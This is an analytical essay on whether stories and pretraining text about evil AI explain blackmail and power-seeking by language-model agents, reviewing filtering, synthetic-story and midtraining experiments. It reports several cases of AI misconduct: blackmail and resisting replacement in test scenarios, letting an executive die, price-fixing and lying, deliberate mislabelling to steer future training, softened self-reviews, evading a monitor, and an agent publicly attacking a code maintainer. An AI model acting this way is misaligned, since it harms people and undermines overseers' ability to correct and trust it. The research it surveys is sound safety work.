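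The team wanted to catch all 230 sample documents about AI misalignment or non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted that this would also remove a lot of harmless text. Much of the removed text was about science, software, ecology or the military. It included a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, which mentioned a robot that looks for land mines. The team presumably removed pages about electrical transformers too.

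The drop from 45% to 31% came from removing nearly everything about AI, fictional or not, so we can't tell how much of it was due to science fiction.

Human villains stayed in the filtered text unless they appeared alongside a robot. This may have mattered in a later test, in which the team trained all four versions on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Every version became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The filtered version's answer to a question about women and men was that men "should hold the majority of decision-making power". A model can apparently adopt an unpleasant persona even if it was trained on very little text about AI.

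Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Doing both reduced the base model's misaligned choices on the article questions from 9% to 4%. But after post-training, removing bad examples made little difference, and whether it helped depended on the wording of the prompt.

This fits the earlier point that AI characters are a small category, so changing it takes little text. Adding documents that made up 1% of the text had a larger effect than removing 9% of it. The added documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it chose the other one. A model trained on the filtered text has read almost nothing about AI, so it has few examples of what a good AI does when its developers want to replace it. The drawback was a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability.

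### What happened after post-training

All the versions then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. After post-training, the model's instructions described it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The next table gives the results on the article questions.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
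|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end only | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI, at the very end only | 0.9% | 9.4% |

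The good-AI documents still had a large effect. But the version trained throughout on documents about bad AIs started out worse behaved than the ordinary version and ended up better behaved. The same thing happened on the textbook questions, where it scored 14.5% and the ordinary version scored 31.3% (lower is better).

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This doesn't explain why late exposure had the opposite effect. The odd version had also begun to behave better early in midtraining, while documents about bad AIs were still arriving, and the team has no clear explanation for this either. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so the results may be partly due to chance.

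The post-training was also a poor match for the test. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the test questions were mostly about topics like deception and power seeking. Better post-training might have achieved as much as the added documents. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size, made the misaligned choice only 7.7% of the time with the same instructions, but its training differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

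OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, training one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

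The good-AI model did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions and the bad-AI model did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In most of the chat tests, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a third model trained on neither set of documents. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the good-AI model behaved better than the bad-AI model, but both behaved better than the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three were about equal on average.

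This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the narrow claim. If stories about treacherous machines make a model treacherous, 340 million tokens of text about such machines should have made blackmail more common. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind might help by making alignment more prominent to the model. They also note that a different mix of documents, or more of them, might have worked better.

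### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with agents. They also used stories, whereas only some of Tice and colleagues' documents were fiction.

The researchers trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. They also trained a comparison model without the stories. The story training is an example of synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text.

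The researchers generated the stories with a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. They gave it the constitution, then a note stating that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI and that one of them appeared below, then a title. The model wrote the rest. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of them, roughly the length of a hundred novels, significantly reduced misconduct in those tests.

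Another set of about 12,000 stories showed an AI with good "mental health". In these, the AI sets healthy boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Many were about hard conversations with users. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to show the reasons for an action as well as the action, which is easier with a narrator than in a chat transcript.

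Adding these stories to the researchers' other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Some of the reduction may have come from the extra text alone. The 12,000 stories added about 30 million tokens, and the blackmail rate also fell as the researchers used more constitution documents.

In the most striking result, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% of runs. A 19% rate is still substantial, but after training on the documents, these models received only generic chat training, without the rest of Anthropic's safety training.

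Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of such documents would last through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They compared a small Claude model trained on constitution documents with one that wasn't. Both improved during reinforcement learning, and the model trained on the documents kept its advantage. These runs don't show how long the effect of the stories would last without the other documents.

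That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training pushes the other way. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs, and wrote documents in which the clerks follow a charter that shares work out fairly and never mentions cost. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest.

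When the researchers later made the model choose between the charter and the lowest price, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed so that the clerk broke the charter's rules by picking the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The experiment contained no villains and very little drama, but it supports the earlier argument that what a model learns from documents matters most where post-training gives no evidence either way. It also suggests that a developer could add excellent stories about loyal AIs and lose much of the benefit if even a few later examples rewarded disloyalty.

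### Does it have to be fiction?

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what made their stories work. They think the focus on psychological health matters, but that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Other kinds of training text have also reduced misconduct. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. With only 3 million tokens of these conversations, average misconduct across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This experiment started from a finished chat model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for the stories. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that training on documents that explain how a model should behave and why also substantially reduced misconduct by agents.

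Tice and colleagues compared fiction with other documents more directly. They made two sets of stories about good characters and added each to filtered training text. One set contained 5,219 public-domain books rewritten to include a friendly AI. The other contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being whose name was a made-up symbol, so that the model would have no earlier associations with the name.

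Neither set did nearly as well as the documents about specific dilemmas, even though the rewritten books contained more text. Tice and colleagues suspect that novels contain little information about AI for their length, because so much of the text is about scenery, plot and other characters. The dilemma documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which may be the main reason they did better.

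The stories about the made-up being did have some effect. When told it was one of these beings, the model chose the misaligned answer less often than the ordinary model did. But its training text had also gone through the filter, which lowered misaligned choices even without any stories, so the stories may not account for the whole reduction.

Training on fiction can also make a model worse. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model had to write harmful training data without alerting a monitor. It succeeded mostly by using fiction and role-play, and the data made a small model misaligned.

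### Writing stories for models

Much of this fiction about good AI came from Hyperstition AI, a project run by Aaron Silverbook. Silverbook writes in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a $5,000 grant paid part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens.

*Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook's first progress report, presents 5,000 machine-written novels that retell popular old plots. In the retelling of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil late in the story. Silverbook reused plots because models writing fiction were bad at stopping at the right point and lost track of which threads they had opened and how much tension had built up. An existing plot gave them a beginning, a middle and an end.

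It also gave them the original conflicts. A retelling that keeps Mark Twain's plot still has Huck's violent father and the two swindlers who join Huck on the raft. If the general claim about plots is right, such a book may improve what a model expects of AIs while giving it more examples of scheming humans.

A second project produced 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about the being with the made-up name. According to *Special Persona Training*, the being is an adviser in some stories and a village elder or an ordinary member of a household in others, and the settings include ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from the constitution.

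Stories about some of those principles, such as avoiding racism or reducing threats to humanity's survival, seemed to need an antagonist. The obvious candidates were "a very racist guy and Doctor Apocalypse", and the project managed to avoid such characters only some of the time.

Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction. Dense, repetitive statements that angelic beings are always good, and that the model is one of them, seemed to work better than stories in which such beings act well. Silverbook also worried about misleading a deployed model into thinking it was an angelic being. One commenter replied that a story could describe the model's real situation through metaphor.

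### Do good AIs need something to struggle against?

Tice et al. and Kutasov et al. both changed what the AIs in their text did. Neither varied how much conflict the text contained or how its human characters behaved, so their results bear almost entirely on the narrow claim.

Tice and colleagues' documents are still informative about conflict, because the good and bad ones started from the same dilemmas, in which an AI could get something by lying, hiding or disobeying. Adding the good ones greatly reduced misaligned choices, so text full of temptation can improve a model's behaviour if the characters resist.

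But a model trained on thousands of stories about AIs resisting temptation may learn that AIs are usually tempted, just as a rule against something can suggest that people do it. If the developer wants an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, the ideal character would hardly be tempted at all.

Suppose an AI runs a public library's catalogue, and a newer system will replace it on Monday. It spends Friday writing notes for its successor and points out that the Mill Street branch files its maps in the wrong place. Nobody opposes anything the AI wants, so the story has no conflict, and few people would read a novel-length version of it.

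Whether a story is interesting matters much less for training than for human readers, because a model processes every page of its training data regardless. *Machining Friction*, an essay that criticises Hyperstition's texts as formulaic, asks whether we want AI fiction to be interesting or "healthy, optimized, and totally fine". A bookshop needs interesting fiction, but a training corpus could include a great deal of fiction that no one would buy. Silverbook suspects the 40,000 stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training.

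But calm stories might leave a model unprepared for a crisis. Baines and colleagues found a similar problem with two of the charter's rules, which appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. After training on the documents, their largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen them. Much of this gain disappeared when the researchers replaced documents showing clerks applying the two rules with general descriptions of clerks who follow them.

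If the same holds for AIs under threat, some of the stories may need to put a character in serious trouble and show what it does, rather than just say that it is loyal and calm. The trouble could come from a shutdown, a mistaken order or a lack of time, and needn't involve a villain. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about ordinary difficult conversations also reduced blackmail, so the trouble may not have to be very dramatic.

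## Is plot conflict the cause, or something else?

Training models on stories about kind AIs can reduce blackmail, but this doesn't show that stories about cruel AIs caused the blackmail. A treatment can work without addressing the cause, as aspirin does with a fever. There are at least five possible explanations for why models seek power when cast as agents, and three of them don't depend on fiction.

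### Five explanations

The broadest explanation is conflict in plots of every kind. In its favour, the email test reads like an office story. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post from May 2026, suggests that the model may have drawn on the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and cast itself as the disgruntled employee. A Claude model has described itself as wearing a blazer, so it isn't far-fetched that a model would take a human role.

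Stories about evil AI are a narrower possible cause than plot conflict. They match the test more closely, since a standard science fiction premise is an AI that discovers a plan to switch it off. HAL 9000, for example, turns on its crew after learning that they mean to disconnect it.

Non-fiction about AI risk is a third possible cause. Essays and research papers explain, step by step, why an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, and the paperclip goal began in a philosopher's thought experiment. The instructions in the email test also told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, which sounds more like a safety paper than a film.

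A model might not need any of this text to learn to avoid shutdown. Being switched off will usually prevent an agent from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, so a capable agent could work out that it should avoid it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Few stories are about price-fixing, but it is an obvious way to raise profits. To blackmail Kyle Johnson, a model would still have to know that people hide affairs, but it could learn that from nonfiction, such as an advice column.

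Finally, training may reward power seeking. If a model is rewarded for finishing tasks and nobody checks how it finished them, training could strengthen a habit of pushing past obstacles. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version of this in everyday work, where AIs that commission reviews of their own work sometimes write instructions that lead to softer reviews. The author tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems. Poorly checked rewards would encourage this behavior even in work that doesn't resemble a thriller.

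Each explanation makes a prediction that helps to separate it from the others:

| Main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Conflict in plots | A human clerk under the same threat schemes about as often as an AI, and both scheme less in a dull inbox |
| Stories about evil AI | An AI schemes more than the clerk, and removing only AI fiction from pretraining narrows the gap |
| Non-fiction about AI risk | Removing only the essays and papers narrows the gap, even with HAL and Skynet left in |
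| The goal in the prompt | Scheming depends on whether it serves the goal, however dully the prompt presents the facts |
| Training that rewards it | Scheming is rare before reinforcement learning and grows during it |

Several of these causes could operate together, and existing experiments tend to change more than one at once. For example, Tice and colleagues' filter removed both fiction and non-fiction about AI.

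The goal in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers left out the mission to serve American interests. The scene doesn't determine the outcome either. *From 8B to Frontier* reran the scenario in which a model can let the executive die, and the rate at which models did so ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The post attributes the difference to whether a model treated its own survival as more important than a human life, an idea that DeepSeek's model explicitly accepted and Claude explicitly rejected. Since these models probably share much of their pretraining text, the difference more likely comes from post-training than from the stories in that text.

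### How Anthropic chose among three hypotheses

Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses for the blackmail: mistaken rewards, bad habits from other training, and a gap in safety training. They favoured the third, arguing that the gap left the model to fall back on its pretraining prior and continue the prompt as a dramatic story.

The evidence for a gap is fairly good. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to some of the chat-based safety exercises, but left the user's request unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its conduct in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain exercises alone. This is what one would expect if the model's good behaviour had been tied to situations that look like chat, but it doesn't show what the model falls back on when a situation looks different.

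Kutasov and colleagues support the claim about pretraining by showing that adding their stories about good AIs reduced misconduct with no other change to the training. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that many such stories could counteract misconduct from almost any cause, including a weak drive for power left by reinforcement learning.

The starting point of these experiments seems more informative than the improvement. The researchers trained a base model only on generic transcripts, with no reinforcement learning, and blackmail was already common. This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning created the tendency to blackmail. The reward explanation isn't fully ruled out, because the transcripts came from Anthropic's own training mix and the model could have picked up habits of earlier models from them.

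Kutasov and colleagues cite the small Claude model as evidence against the two hypotheses that blame training, because its misconduct fell during reinforcement learning even without the constitution documents. But that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about whether practice at coding or using tools might teach a model to blackmail.

Another of their findings makes it harder to distinguish a gap from a mistaken reward. They tried choosing training examples with the preference model, a program that scores answers and supplies rewards during post-training. This worked worse than choosing examples in which the AI did nothing wrong. The researchers think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations. If so, any rewards it gave there may sometimes have favoured the wrong answer.

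The model misbehaved more under names other than Claude. This is better evidence for personas, because an agent that reasoned only from its goal should act the same under any name. But the result fits a persona learned from films, essays or human characters about equally well.

Reasoning from goals may still play a large part. In one sample transcript, a model trained on ethical advice still accepted the mission to serve American interests. It considered five options, including blackmail, and decided that the mission required legitimate means. The training may have given the model a better character, or the model may reason from its goal as before but have learned what the goal doesn't permit.

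The idea that the model responded as if it were in a dramatic story has the least support, because none of these experiments varied how dramatic the scenario was.

### Doubts about the announcement

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. Anthropic's public statement in May 2026 was more confident. Euronews (2026) reported that the company believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web called this explanation plausible but thought it was "harder to say" whether the explanation was complete. Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large.

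*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes the most detailed objection. The post uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. It accepts that models pick up some bad behaviour from characters in pretraining, but says most of it probably comes from human characters. It argues that nothing in Anthropic's research gives reason to blame evil AIs rather than, say, an employee upset about being fired. It also points out that conversations giving ethical advice reduced misconduct more efficiently than stories did.

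One commenter on the post replied that the cause of the blackmail and the best cure for it are separate questions. Post-training can fix a problem that began in pretraining, so the success of the advice conversations doesn't count against stories as the cause. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the main objection. The good-AI stories show that text can influence an agent, but not which text originally did. In OpenAI's experiment, adding documents about bad AIs didn't make blackmail more common than adding no documents, which also casts some doubt on Anthropic's wording.

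The post also argues that removing stories probably wouldn't do much about power seeking in a very capable AI. A model that can work out that editing a test will make its code pass doesn't need a story to suggest the idea. It could also learn from the Spanish conquest of the Americas, or from what happened to horses once they were no longer useful, that the strong sometimes displace the weak. This argument supports the explanations that don't involve fiction, though it concerns future systems more than Claude Opus 4.

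### Scenes built like plots

The email test includes a threat, a secret and a deadline. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their original report (quoted by Willison) that putting so many important details next to each other may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model was inclined to use everything it was given.

Some critics also question the researchers' motives. One told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That aim is a reason to expect a vivid scenario, though it doesn't make the result false.

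Another complaint is that nobody had said what real situation the test represents. If no company would ever send a model such emails, it is unclear what harm the model's answer predicts. One of the researchers replied that the aim was only to show that such failures exist, because safety training was supposed to prevent blackmail even in far-fetched situations and had not done so.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the tests on similar grounds. If post-training is supposed to make a model play one helpful character consistently, a strange scene can show where it fails. A researcher whom Zvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* says that prompts tuned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked without changes on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which probably wouldn't happen as readily if the prompts exploited a quirk of one model.

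These are good defences of the test as a way to find failures. The test is much less useful for finding their cause. The same scene contains a thriller plot, a threatened AI, language from safety research and a goal that blackmail would serve, so all five explanations predict misbehaviour.

The most informative attempt to separate plot conflict from other possible causes came from a critic who rewrote the scenario to resemble ordinary business. In the rewrite, the company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, the staff behaved more professionally, and the schedule was less rushed. The critic ran three versions ten times each, two with the affair and one without. Only one of the 30 runs contained blackmail, though the model often told other employees about the affair. But the model accepted the change without resistance in only about half the runs, and in its reasoning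 it usually described the switch as something like its own death.

The critic then took one of these versions and deleted the instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to pursue its goals. In ten new runs, the model no longer talked about survival and did nothing to resist the switch. Deleting the same instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

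The samples were small and informal, and the critic changed many details at once. Still, they suggest that a dramatic scene can bring out self-preservation without the instruction, and that the instruction can bring it out in a much calmer scene. Plot conflict alone doesn't explain the result in the calmer scene, where the one-sentence instruction made most of the difference. The instruction may have prompted the model to reason from its goals, or it may have sounded like the literature on AI risk.

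Whether the model believes the scenario is real also seems to matter. Anthropic's original 2025 report, *Agentic Misalignment*, found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. This doesn't clearly count against the dramatic story account, because characters in stories usually believe their world is real too. A model that suspects a test may also be predicting how an assistant behaves when tested, which is different from recognising fiction. The pattern may not be general. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered about as often when it had voiced a suspicion of being tested as when it hadn't.

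Lynch and colleagues also found misconduct in a task with almost no drama. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions in a set of transcripts. Claude models often gave a wrong label when the prompt said the correct one would be used to train future models against behaviour Claude considered right. They mislabelled much less often when the stated consequence was reversed. The labelling model faced no shutdown, secret or deadline, and the prompt had not given it the goal it was protecting. Its values probably came largely from post-training, so neither plot conflict nor a goal in the prompt explains the mislabelling well.

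Coercion also happens outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it. No researcher had scripted this situation, though a single incident can't show how common such behavior is.

### Do personas explain heavily trained agents?

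Agents may behave less like characters as companies do more reinforcement learning, which would weaken every explanation based on stories. Marks and colleagues point out that programs have learned chess and Go without studying human games. These programs play to win very effectively, though they had no text from which to learn a persona. Enough reinforcement learning might also lead a language model to pursue goals without relying on a persona.

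The first of their two reasons to expect personas to last is that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, much as evolution made wings, flippers and hands from the same forelimb bones. A model that can already simulate many people pursuing goals doesn't need a new way to pursue them, especially if developers mostly reward what a helpful professional might do.

The other is that post-training may mainly bring out abilities a model already has. The evidence is mixed. In one study Marks and colleagues cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Their impression that personas remained a good guide through 2025 is useful, but it is only an impression and comes from the company that makes the models.

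One critic doubts that the persona theory predicts much. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters could have said that the theory implied this too, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners. Sam Marks replied that the training examples contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, and beginners rarely add flaws that way. His reply is convincing about that experiment, but predictions made before the results are known would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards.

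Personas could also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour even if every answer sounds like a person. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that a company has trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a particular user talking. The system as a whole would then maximise engagement even though none of the characters was trying to, so studying any one of them would not reveal it.

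Other researchers expect the Assistant to persist but gradually change. A model rewarded for completing tasks might still describe itself as honest while counting fewer statements as lies. Goals that help with many tasks, such as gathering resources, could become habits that no longer depend on any task. If the model came to seek power this way, the text its character came from would explain little of that behavior.

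Some odd AI behaviour seems to have no obvious precedent in fiction. Recent Gemini models have disputed the current year and treated real requests as simulations. A commenter on *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* remarks that AIs disputing the date are not a common theme in science fiction.

Marks and colleagues think personas are most likely to fail in settings unlike anything a human has experienced, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Today's office agents read emails, write to colleagues and answer to a boss. The training text contains many examples of real and fictional people doing all of this, so personas are probably a better guide to these agents than they would be to a system running the factories.
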